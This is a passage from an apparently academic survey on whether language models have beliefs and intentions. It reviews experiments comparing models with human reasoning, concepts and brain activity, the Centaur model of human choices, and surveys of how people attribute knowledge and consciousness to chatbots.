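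Theories of mind also set different standards for intention. Psychofunctionalists would look for the planning processes that psychologists find in people, and these experiments don't come close to showing them. On Lewis's theory, a state must play most of the role that everyday psychology gives to intention, so the missing commitment is a serious gap but may not rule out intention. An interpretationist would ask whether ascribing an intention helps predict what the model does over a whole task.

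Explicit plans may fill part of the gap. A coding agent that writes a list of steps can follow it for hours, tick off what it has done and reject changes that would conflict with a later step. If its harness saves the list, the plan can outlast any set of activations. The agent would then meet Bratman's conditions better than the poet does, but only by relying on a text file, much as Otto relies on his notebook to remember where the museum is.

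## Comparisons with human minds and brains

A coding agent that keeps its plan in a text file works differently from a person who keeps hers in her head. According to psychofunctionalism, such differences could settle whether the agent has intentions. On other theories, likeness to people is indirect evidence, because people certainly have beliefs, desires and intentions, and a network that resembles them in relevant ways may have them too. Researchers have therefore compared networks' mistakes, concepts and methods with those of people, and networks' internal activity with brain activity. But language models learn from human writing, so they may resemble people only because they imitate them.

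### Mistakes in reasoning

Suppose someone argues that all students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. Many people accept this, although the readers who write essays might not include any students. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form whose conclusion is that some students are professors. Psychologists call this a content effect, because what the argument is about affects how people judge its logic.

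Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested five models from Google and OpenAI and nearly 1,000 people in the UK. They wrote new problems, so that the models could not have seen them in training, and used three tasks:

- Completing a comparison. If puddles are bigger than seas, are seas bigger or smaller than puddles?
- Judging whether arguments like the ones about students are valid.
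- Choosing which cards to turn over. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 breaks the rule, but many people choose D and 3. Other versions used realistic rules, for example about passengers who need a passport.

People and models mostly got the comparisons right, whatever the subject. Both did better on the arguments when the logical answer was also believable. Realistic rules helped people on the card task and clearly helped three of the five models. On the comparisons and arguments, models tended to be less confident about the problems that people took longer to answer.

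The errors on the card task were less alike. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions. The models did this less often, and were more likely than people to choose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. Some of this difference depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations for the similarity, which their experiment can't distinguish. Models may copy the bad inferences that people write down. Or people and models may both rely on believability because it usually works, since most of what people encounter and write is believable.

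The models in that study date from 2022 and 2023. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 newer models on 160 arguments. The best four, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged at least 99% of the arguments correctly, and believability changed their accuracy by less than two percentage points. On average, the 14 models were 11 percentage points more accurate when logic and believability agreed.

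That average is hard to interpret, because the researchers counted nonsense conclusions, such as one about "zimons" and "glorps", as unbelievable. A program that had no beliefs about the subject and rejected every argument would therefore have scored 78% where logic and believability agreed and 26% where they conflicted. The model with the largest gap, Llama 3.2 3B, rejected 84% of the valid arguments, so this probably explains much of its gap. Other researchers have found content effects in further kinds of inference, but the mechanism is poorly understood, according to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025).

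The best models' near-perfect scores make them less like most people, but this seems a poor reason to consider them worse candidates for having beliefs than earlier models. Poddar and colleagues cite evidence that people with autistic traits show less belief bias than others, and these people have beliefs too. Belief bias is common in human reasoning, but its absence would be evidence against a model having beliefs only under a theory that ties belief to such features.

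### What makes something a mop

Jane ties a bundle of thick cloth to a stick to wipe up spilled water, and John later uses it for that. Is it a mop? According to a psychological theory called HIPE, people answer such questions with a small causal model that includes why someone made the object, what the user wants, what the object is like physically, and what the user does with it. The maker's purpose and the user's goal should matter less once people know the object's physical properties and what the user does with it.

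*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (Musker and Pavlick, 2023) used stories that psychologists had written in 2004 to test the theory on people. Each variant of the mop story changes one factor. In one, the object comes together by accident while Jane is clearing the attic. In another, John grabs it absent-mindedly while looking for food. In a third, the bundle is made of plastic bags, and in a fourth, John presses the bare end of the stick against the water. The researchers asked whether "mop" was the right word, whether the story illustrated what a mop is for, and whether the water would get wiped up. They did the same for a pencil and a whistle.

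GPT-4 rated the cases on the same 1-to-7 scale as people, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with theirs, where 1 would mean that both put all the cases in the same order. GPT-3 did better with yes-or-no questions, where its correlation of 0.81 also looks fairly high. But the theory makes six predictions about which of two factors matters more, and GPT-3's answers agreed with only four, when guessing would get three. A model can therefore have a high overall correlation with people's answers without showing the pattern that the theory describes. GPT-3 had also answered 13 of 15 simple questions about mops, pencils and whistles correctly, so this failure was not apparent from its ordinary use of the words.

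Musker and Pavlick hesitate to infer that GPT-4 processes these words as people do. They suggest that its success may instead reveal a limitation of the test. Psychologists generally assume that people's concepts of such objects depend on experience of the physical world. If a model without that experience gives the same answers as people, those answers can't show that someone has had the experience.

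Goldstein and Levinstein are more willing to credit GPT-4 with causal models, because probes have found internal models of other things in other networks. Those findings make the hypothesis more plausible, but nobody probed GPT-4 for causal models. The stories were nearly 20 years old, so they might have been in GPT-4's training data. Both language models are now several generations out of date.

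### Colours, directions and everyday objects

Concepts are also related to one another. Orange is closer to red than to blue, and north is opposite south. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022), who tested whether GPT-3 had learned such relations from text. They showed it small grids of zeros with a single 1 and gave it a few examples of how to describe the position of the 1. After examples that included only north and east, GPT-3 could also identify south and west, including in grids of new sizes.

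The model might simply have memorised descriptions of similar grids. To check, the researchers rotated the grids, which made the usual labels wrong but kept the relations between them. GPT-3 could still generalise from the examples. Similarly, given examples that paired shades of red with the numbers computers use for them, it could match numbers to shades of blue.

Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that text-only models arrange their vectors for colour words somewhat as people's similarity judgments arrange the colours. This doesn't show that the models use the arrangement. Patel and Pavlick's experiment is better evidence of use, because GPT-3 had to apply the relations to labels it had just been given. However, the experiment doesn't show how the network did this.

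Changde Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, extended the comparison to 1,854 everyday objects. They repeatedly asked models which of three objects was the odd one out, then identified the dimensions that best explained the answers. Many dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food, and they resembled the ones behind human choices. This similarity matters for structural theories of content, but much less for whether a model believes anything, since we can learn that someone knows a crow is more like a gull than a spoon without learning anything about their other beliefs or what they want.

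### New combinations and variables

Fodor and Pylyshyn had challenged those who model the mind with neural networks to explain systematicity, the ability to recombine the parts of familiar thoughts. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) compared people with a small transformer on this ability, using invented words. "Dax" might mean a red circle and "lug" a blue one, while "fep" means that the item before it appears three times. A learner who knows "dax" and "lug" and has seen "dax fep" paired with three red circles should respond to "lug fep" with three blue circles.

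The researchers trained the transformer on many puzzles of this kind. The words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next, so the network had to work out the meanings from the examples each time. On new puzzles, people and the network both gave the right answer about four times out of five. They also made similar errors, such as translating each word separately in order, but the researchers had put errors like these into the training answers, so this similarity came partly from the training.

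The result shows that a standard network can learn to recombine familiar parts without a built-in symbol system. However, the network needed practice designed for the purpose, and it failed when a task required longer outputs or more complex sentence structures than it had practised. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that human thought is systematic without such training. Lake and Baroni could answer that children get years of practice at combining words.

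Ordinary language training can also produce general rules. Millière and Buckner report that models trained only on sentences whose subject is next to the verb can still make the two agree when many words separate them. But language models are trained on far more words than any child encounters, so they probably learn differently even if they end up with similar abilities.

Another well-known failure is the "reversal curse". Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on a statement of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". Models can usually reverse the statement if it is in the prompt, so the problem seems to be in how they retrieve facts from their weights rather than in their ability to reason about the relation. People can also struggle to recall things in reverse, such as the alphabet, but someone who learns that Ava is the new mayor can normally say who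 the new mayor is.

To reason with general rules, a system also has to keep track of which value goes with which variable. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière (2025) trained a transformer on short programs. A program might set a to 7, b to a, and c to b, with irrelevant assignments mixed in, and the network had to give the value of c. At first it output random numbers. Later it relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the beginning of the program. Finally it learned to follow the chain. By altering the network's activations, the researchers found that it used them somewhat like a computer's memory, with attention heads moving values from one position to another.

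The network's method resembles that of a conventional computer. Whether it also resembles the method people use depends on how brains keep track of variables, which remains an open question. Either way, the method is relevant to the language-of-thought theory, because the network's processing responds to structure.

### A model trained on ten million human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The training left the original weights unchanged and added 0.15% more.

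The researchers measured Centaur's fit by the probability it gave to what people actually did:

average loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th choice, and N is the number of choices. A lower loss means a better fit. A loss of 0.44, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%. The table converts the published losses in this way:

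| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice among three options, after training on similar tasks with other numbers of options | 66% | 54% | 38% |

The familiar task in the second row is the two-step task. A player picks one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other. On the planet, the player picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a rocket goes to the planet it rarely visits and the player finds treasure there. A player who goes by habit will pick the same rocket again, while one who plans will switch, because the other rocket is more likely to go to that planet. Some people mostly go by habit and others mostly plan. When Centaur played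 by itself, its games showed a similar mixture. Its training included the rocket version, but the new test used a story about magic carpets.

In a set of economic games, Centaur also correctly predicted 64% of human responses but only 35% of an artificial player's. The people in the original study had shown the same pattern.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour, not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The same method could fit data of any kind, human or not. Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they say the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory. As an example of how it can help, they describe an experiment in which people chose between two products based on expert ratings. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule didn't, and used them to improve the rule.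 The new rule, which weighs the number of good ratings against the reliability of the experts, fitted the data as well as Centaur did. This is useful psychology, but it also shows that a good fit on this task doesn't require a model as complex as Centaur.

Centaur's fit is an odd kind of evidence about its own beliefs, because it predicts the choices of thousands of different people, and its correct predictions are primarily evidence about those people. Its behaviour resembles that of someone who wants treasure only when it plays by itself, which again raises the question of whether the model or a character has the desire.

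### The ascription fallacy

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) accuse researchers of an "ascription fallacy", which is to observe that a machine performs like a person, infer that it works like one, and then explain its output with a theory of how people produce theirs. The inference fails because different processes can have the same input-output mapping, as the two programs for adding numbers did.

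Their objection is especially strong for Centaur, because it was trained to match people. They apply it to one of Centaur's more surprising successes, predicting how long people took to answer. People take longer when a choice is more uncertain, and Binz and colleagues estimated that uncertainty from the spread of Centaur's probabilities. But any model that accurately reproduced how people's choices were divided would do well on this measure, whatever happened inside it.

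Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that matching Centaur is easy. They gave five general-purpose models a description of the two-step task and compared their choices with 300 human decisions. By the measure in the table, the models scored between 56% and 58%, not far below Centaur's 60%. However, the models could look up which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round, which human players couldn't know. When the researchers withheld this information from two of the models, their scores fell to about 51% and 50%, close to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that general-purpose models can match Centaur under fair conditions.

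They then checked Centaur for four features of how people are thought to do the task: learning a little from each reward, planning with a model of where the rockets go, remembering the first choice until the outcome, and having a limited memory. They credited Centaur only with remembering the first choice. Its unlimited memory is a clear difference from people. Their conclusion that it doesn't plan with a model is less secure, because they based it on the network's design and didn't examine its activations. A network can learn a representation that nobody designed into it, as Othello-GPT did with the board. Before concluding that Centaur doesn't represent the rockets' usual destinations, researchers would have to look for such a representation and test any candidate by altering it.

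A shared mechanism isn't always necessary, though. Da Pelo and colleagues note that aeroplanes and birds fly by different mechanisms. Studying an aeroplane would teach us little about how birds flap their wings, but the aeroplane does fly. If belief is like flight in this respect, a network can have beliefs without working as people do, and denying that it has them because it works differently would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. The ascription fallacy is a mistake about explaining human thought, so avoiding it doesn't settle whether the machine has thoughts of its own.

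Da Pelo and colleagues allow that some cognition may not use human mechanisms. They suggest a "minimal cognitive core" that apes could share, in which a system combines perceptions, draws inferences that respond to feedback, and acts on its surroundings in a continuous loop. Centaur would fail this test because it has no senses or body. Whether an agent that runs programs and reads the results would pass depends on what counts as perception and action.

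### Predicting brain activity

Some researchers compare networks with brains directly. Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. The method works roughly like this:

1. Give the network the same text and record its activations at each choice and each outcome.
2. Train a linear regression to predict the activity in one region of one person's brain from those activations.
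3. Test the regression on a part of the scan that it was not trained on.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and actual activity, and average it over people and regions.

Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. The highest correlation was about 0.37, so the predictions accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in the signal. The variables of a conventional psychological model did substantially worse, but there are also far fewer of them for a regression to use.

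A second test used brain scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's advantage over Llama was only 0.007 in correlation on average, and it was not statistically significant in any single layer. So training on human choices made at most a slight difference to how well the model's activations predicted brain activity during reading.

Published scores are often higher than these because researchers divide by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation any model could achieve. Brain scans are noisy, so the same person reading the same sentence twice will produce somewhat different signals. If the ceiling is 0.4 and a model reaches 0.3, its adjusted score is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) reported that the best language models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in brain responses to sentences. This doesn't show that the models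 contain everything the brain does, because explainable variance is only the part of the signal that a model could predict despite the noise. With a ceiling of 0.32, a perfect adjusted score would still leave about 90% of the variation in the signal unexplained (1 − 0.32² ≈ 0.90).

Simple baselines can also predict brain activity surprisingly well. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined three datasets often used for such comparisons. Brain signals change slowly, so measurements taken close together are similar. If researchers assign moments to training and testing at random, a regression can predict well just by exploiting this similarity. A feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted brain activity better than a language model did. In one dataset, sentence length and position in the passage explained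 the success of an untrained network. Binz and colleagues avoided the timing problem in the two-step task by testing on a separate block of the scan.

Da Pelo and colleagues instead asked general-purpose models to write down the activity of 14 brain regions at each choice. The average correlation with real scans was as high as 0.93. But the researchers had put an example of typical activity in the instructions, and they measured how well each answer matched the pattern across regions. If some regions are nearly always more active than others, a model could get a high correlation by repeating the example every time. The researchers acknowledge that their result is not comparable with Centaur's 0.37.

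A good score has the same limitation as a successful probe, since the network may not use the information that predicts the brain's activity. The score also does not show that the network and the brain process this information in the same way. When both respond to the same sentence, their states will vary with its length, subject and grammar, even if they process it differently.

### How much likeness counts

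Theories of belief disagree about which similarities between a network and a person support ascribing beliefs to the network. If both keep a fact in a single state that guides many actions, this supports ascribing a belief on Lewis's theory, because everyday psychology gives belief that role. If both wrongly accept the argument about essays more often than the one about professors, Lewis's theory gives little reason to treat this as relevant. Psychofunctionalists would treat both similarities as relevant, while interpretationists would treat neither as relevant in itself.

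Likewise, differences from humans don't count against a network's having beliefs unless we add a theory on which belief requires the human way of doing things. A network may, for example, remember every word of a long conversation, reason without belief bias and follow an algorithm that no brain uses. Scientists can't establish that the human way is necessary by the same experiments that reveal these differences.

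Imitation weakens the positive evidence too. A human-like answer from a language model is weaker evidence of belief than the same answer from an alien who had never met us, because the model learned from human writing. But imitation doesn't rule out belief, since children also learn much of how they reason and speak from other people. Similarities that a network couldn't have copied from people are more informative. Othello-GPT, for instance, developed an internal representation of the board from randomly generated games that no person had played.

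Researchers could test for copying by removing fallacious arguments from a model's training text, or by replacing that text with text whose authors reason perfectly about a world where different things are believable. If the model still favoured believable conclusions, it would not have learned to do so just by copying people's mistakes. That would support Lampinen and colleagues' second explanation, that people and models rely on believability because it usually gives the right answer.

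## Surveys of how people attribute mental states to AI

People who use chatbots attribute mental states to them without relying on experiments on how the networks work. Psychologists and philosophers have studied these attributions, mostly by surveying people in the United States. They have asked about consciousness and feelings more often than about belief, and people answer the two kinds of question very differently.

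### More thought than feeling

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults to rate how capable they thought ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Ten of the states related to intelligence, such as knowing, planning and deciding, and ten to experience, such as fear, pleasure and hope. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

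The list did not include believing or intending; the closest items were "knowing" and "planning". Some of the intelligence items can be attributed to a machine without implying that it has a mind, as when people say a phone has memory.

The participants also answered questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. They then saw what they thought was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often. So people do not seem to apply one general attitude about ChatGPT's mind to every question.

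In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. These correspond to Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances, and all three videos included the same explanation of how models learn from data. Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, including the ability to have intentions. The companion video raised their ratings, but the other two made no difference. A second study of 604 people nine months later had the same result.

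The companion video described models as having agency and intentions, so some viewers may just have repeated what they heard. But if less than five minutes of video can change the ratings, those ratings can't be based very firmly on what people have seen models do.

### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious

The best-known survey is about consciousness. In July 2023, Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). A third chose 1. The other two-thirds, who chose higher numbers, were the basis for headlines such as Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. The University of Waterloo similarly reported in *Is AI conscious?* (2024) that two-thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness.

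That two-thirds includes anyone who answered 2 out of 100, though, and the average rating was only about 26. When Colombatto and colleagues asked the same question in the summer of 2024, 57% gave more than the lowest rating, but half of all participants answered 6 or less. Someone who answers 6 may mean only that they can't rule it out.

In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more often ascribed more consciousness to it. Colombatto told Imprint, a student newspaper, that the researchers had expected the opposite, because frequent users might come to see it as a tool. She added that they didn't know whether using ChatGPT more led people to ascribe consciousness to it or the reverse. In the 2024 survey, how often people used chatbots no longer predicted their ratings once the researchers took other kinds of AI use into account. Use of social AI, such as the companion app Replika, did predict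 them. The earlier result may therefore have had more to do with people who turn to chatbots for company than with familiarity.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* reports a larger survey, conducted in 2025 by the Collective Intelligence Project, of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries. About a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical about machine consciousness, and southern Europeans were more open to it. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), recent surveys have compared AI systems with a wide range of things, from rocks to humans. People rated the AI systems within a fairly narrow range for mind and moral status, though there were significant differences among them.

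Experts are more sceptical about consciousness. Peters (2026) writes in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that most of them see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. He cites, among other sources, a 2025 survey of AI researchers and the public by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues. That survey was about subjective experience, so it doesn't measure what experts think about belief. Millière and Buckner find no such agreement about intelligence and understanding.

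### A robot that pollutes the groundwater

Vignette experiments test attributions by changing one detail of a story at a time. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, had 513 US participants each read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot "who can take his own decisions". The story also said whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether many people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Participants then answered on scales from 1 to 7:

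- **Knowledge.** When the story said that Jarvis knew, people agreed that he knew, and overall they agreed about as strongly for the robot as for the employee and the company.
- **Desire.** People tended to disagree that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater, again with no significant difference between the three.
- **Wrongness.** This depended mainly on whether Jarvis knew, and hardly at all on what Jarvis was.
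- **Blame.** When people fell ill, the robot received less blame than the employee or the company. A robot that knowingly caused illness even received less blame than one that knowingly took the same risk and was lucky.

Participants also rated whether Jarvis had acted intentionally, but Stuart and Kneer compared the three agents only on knowledge and desire. Their preferred explanation for the odd result about blame is that people look for a responsible human once someone has been hurt.

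The result about knowledge is weaker than it looks, because the story had told participants that the robot knew. Readers accept such statements in fiction, as when a fable says that a fox knows where the grapes are. A better test would describe what the robot had detected and done, and let participants decide whether it knew. The ratings may also reflect a reluctance to blame the robot. When the story said that Jarvis knew, participants rated the robot's knowledge lower than the employee's if there was illness, but not if there was none. Yet the weather after Jarvis spread the fertiliser can't affect what he knew when he did it.

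### Whether people mean it literally

Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people meant "knew" literally. On a single screen, participants rated four statements: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that he "knew" (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. Someone who uses "knew" loosely for robots should prefer the version in quotation marks or the one about information. But the pattern of answers did not differ significantly among the robot, the company and the employee.

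This is some evidence against a purely figurative reading. However, participants rated each statement separately, so they could agree with all four without choosing between them. They also accepted "knew" for a company, though they may not have thought a company knows things the way a person does.

Other evidence suggests that people often don't mean such statements literally. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, quotes the example of people who say that their robot lawnmower wants to avoid trees but would deny that it has desires. Datteri describes several things that someone might mean by "The robot believes that this is an apple":

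- A realist means that the robot has this belief.
- A reductionist thinks robots have no beliefs, but uses the sentence to convey something else that is true, such as that the robot's object detector has produced the output "apple".
- A fictionalist means that it is true in a story, as when an adult and a child pretend that the robot is their friend.
- An instrumentalist treats the sentence as true in order to predict what the robot will do, and may have no opinion about whether it has a mind.

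Datteri argues that attributing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it. If so, an instrumentalist with no opinion about the robot's mind isn't attributing anything, and a researcher who counts that person's questionnaire answer as an attribution overcounts attributions.

Peters adds that social motives may shape what people say about AI. A company may advertise an AI companion that "cares" while stating on a help page that it is not sentient. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected, and a member of a fan forum may call a chatbot conscious out of loyalty to the group. Peters writes about consciousness but thinks much of this applies to attributions of other mental states too. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that some users may not themselves know how seriously they mean what they say.

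To find out, researchers would have to measure more than what people say. Peters suggests looking at whether people use the claim in their reasoning, whether they keep to it despite evidence against it, and how they respond on indirect measures such as reaction times. Suppose a user says that the travel assistant thinks the last train leaves at 11 pm. Researchers could explain how the model works and see whether she stands by the word "thinks", replaces it with "has the information", or says that she was speaking loosely. They could then ask her the same questions about a colleague, a lawnmower and a character in a novel, and see which answers are most like those she gave about the assistant. Asking her to predict what the assistant will say next wouldn't help, because a realist and an instrumentalist would make the same prediction.

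In the advice experiment, people who ascribed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general but were no more likely to take its advice.

### The argument from ordinary practice

Cappelen and Dever take everyday descriptions of what ChatGPT does as their starting point. Alex Grzankowski and colleagues, in *Deflating Deflationism*, give ordinary practice a more limited role. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

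1. We can't observe other people's minds directly, so we infer them from what people say and do. If we had exchanged letters with someone for a lifetime, we wouldn't need to meet them to conclude that they had a mind.
2. It would be arbitrary to apply a stricter standard to a machine just because it is a machine.
3. Language models appear to answer questions, give advice and reason, and people naturally respond by ascribing mental states to them.
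4. So we have a reason to ascribe such states to language models, unless something defeats it.
5. Some states, such as belief and desire, are undemanding on at least some plausible theories. Consciousness seems to require much more, so ordinary practice supports ascribing it much less.

Grzankowski and colleagues use Fodor's conditions for belief as their example of an undemanding theory. The theory may leave out much of what human belief involves, such as its emotional side. They reply that a model that met the conditions would still have a simpler state that is mental in its own right.

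The survey ratings fit this division, since people readily credit ChatGPT with knowing and planning but hardly at all with feeling. But we can't conclude from the ratings that a system needs little to have beliefs. If belief requires consciousness, as some supporters of phenomenal intentionality think, then a reason to doubt that models are conscious is also a reason to doubt that they have beliefs.

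The second step is also open to question. Refusing to attribute a mind to a language model only because it is a machine would be arbitrary, but language models learned from human writing, so a letter from one is weaker evidence of a mind than the same letter from a stranger.

### How much wide agreement is worth

People easily ascribe mental states. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants described geometric shapes moving on a screen as if the shapes had beliefs and desires. Users readily credited ELIZA with understanding, which Weizenbaum called "powerful delusional thinking". Technical knowledge does not always prevent such attributions. In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious.

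The value of an attribution as evidence depends on how much more likely people are to make it when it is true:

odds after = odds before × P(people ascribe beliefs, if it has them) / P(people ascribe beliefs, if it has none)

Suppose people would ascribe beliefs to a fluent chatbot 90% of the time if it had them and 80% of the time if it didn't. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the chatbot had beliefs should then raise that estimate only to 53% on learning that a person ascribed beliefs to it. Asking a thousand more people wouldn't help much, because they would all be responding to the same fluent text, and if it misled one of them it would probably mislead the others. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that everyone who ascribes a mind to language models could be wrong.

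They hold, though, that anyone who rejects a widespread practice should explain how so many people came to be mistaken. That is easy for ELIZA, because we know how simple its program was. There is also at least a partial explanation for why people attribute consciousness to language models. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) reports that phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and references to a personal history all make people more likely to attribute experience to a chatbot. A developer could add these by changing the chatbot's standing instructions, without altering its weights. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which such signs of self-reflection and emotion affected perceived consciousness more than apparent knowledge did.

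Attributions of knowledge are harder to explain away like this, because a travel assistant won't appear to know the timetable for long unless it usually gets the trains right. But *The Embodied Hijack* cites evidence that users also take fluent answers as a sign of understanding, even when the model's performance on unfamiliar tasks suggests otherwise. People's attributions therefore give us a reason to investigate whether a model has beliefs, and a somewhat weaker reason to investigate whether it is conscious. Most of the evidence about beliefs, though, has to come from controlled tests and from examining the network's internals.

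### What people's usage says about the word "belief"

People's attributions may also be evidence about the concept of belief, even if they are not evidence about the machine. Grzankowski and colleagues compare "belief" with "plant". Biologists can correct ordinary usage in some cases, for example by pointing out that kelp is not a plant. But usage also helps to settle which natural group the word refers to. "Plant" fits the group of all green plants better than a narrower one such as the chlorophytes, which leaves out too much of what people call plants. Similarly, if people readily say that language models believe things, that is some reason to prefer an account of belief that covers language models.

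Only literal uses should count for this purpose. Remarks about what a lawnmower "wants" are no reason to revise a theory of desire, so researchers would first have to find out whether people mean their attributions literally. The argument also depends on how words get their meaning. On one theory, "belief" refers to whatever underlies the standard examples, which are the beliefs of people and perhaps some animals. If language models lacked it, calling their states beliefs would be a mistake however many people did so, just as it was a mistake to call whales fish. If usage sets the boundary instead, the word might come to cover language models because people kept applying it to them. "Language models have beliefs" would then become true without any change in the models, and we could infer less from it about how far they resemble us.

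The ratings of ChatGPT also bear on whether belief requires feeling. Lewis defines belief by the assumptions of everyday psychology. If people say that something knows a great deal and feels almost nothing, then feeling is probably not a requirement for knowledge in everyday psychology. Supporters of phenomenal intentionality could answer that their theory is about what makes a thought be about something, a question most people have never considered. Researchers could test the everyday concept of belief more directly by asking people whether something that felt nothing could still believe that the last train leaves at 11 pm.
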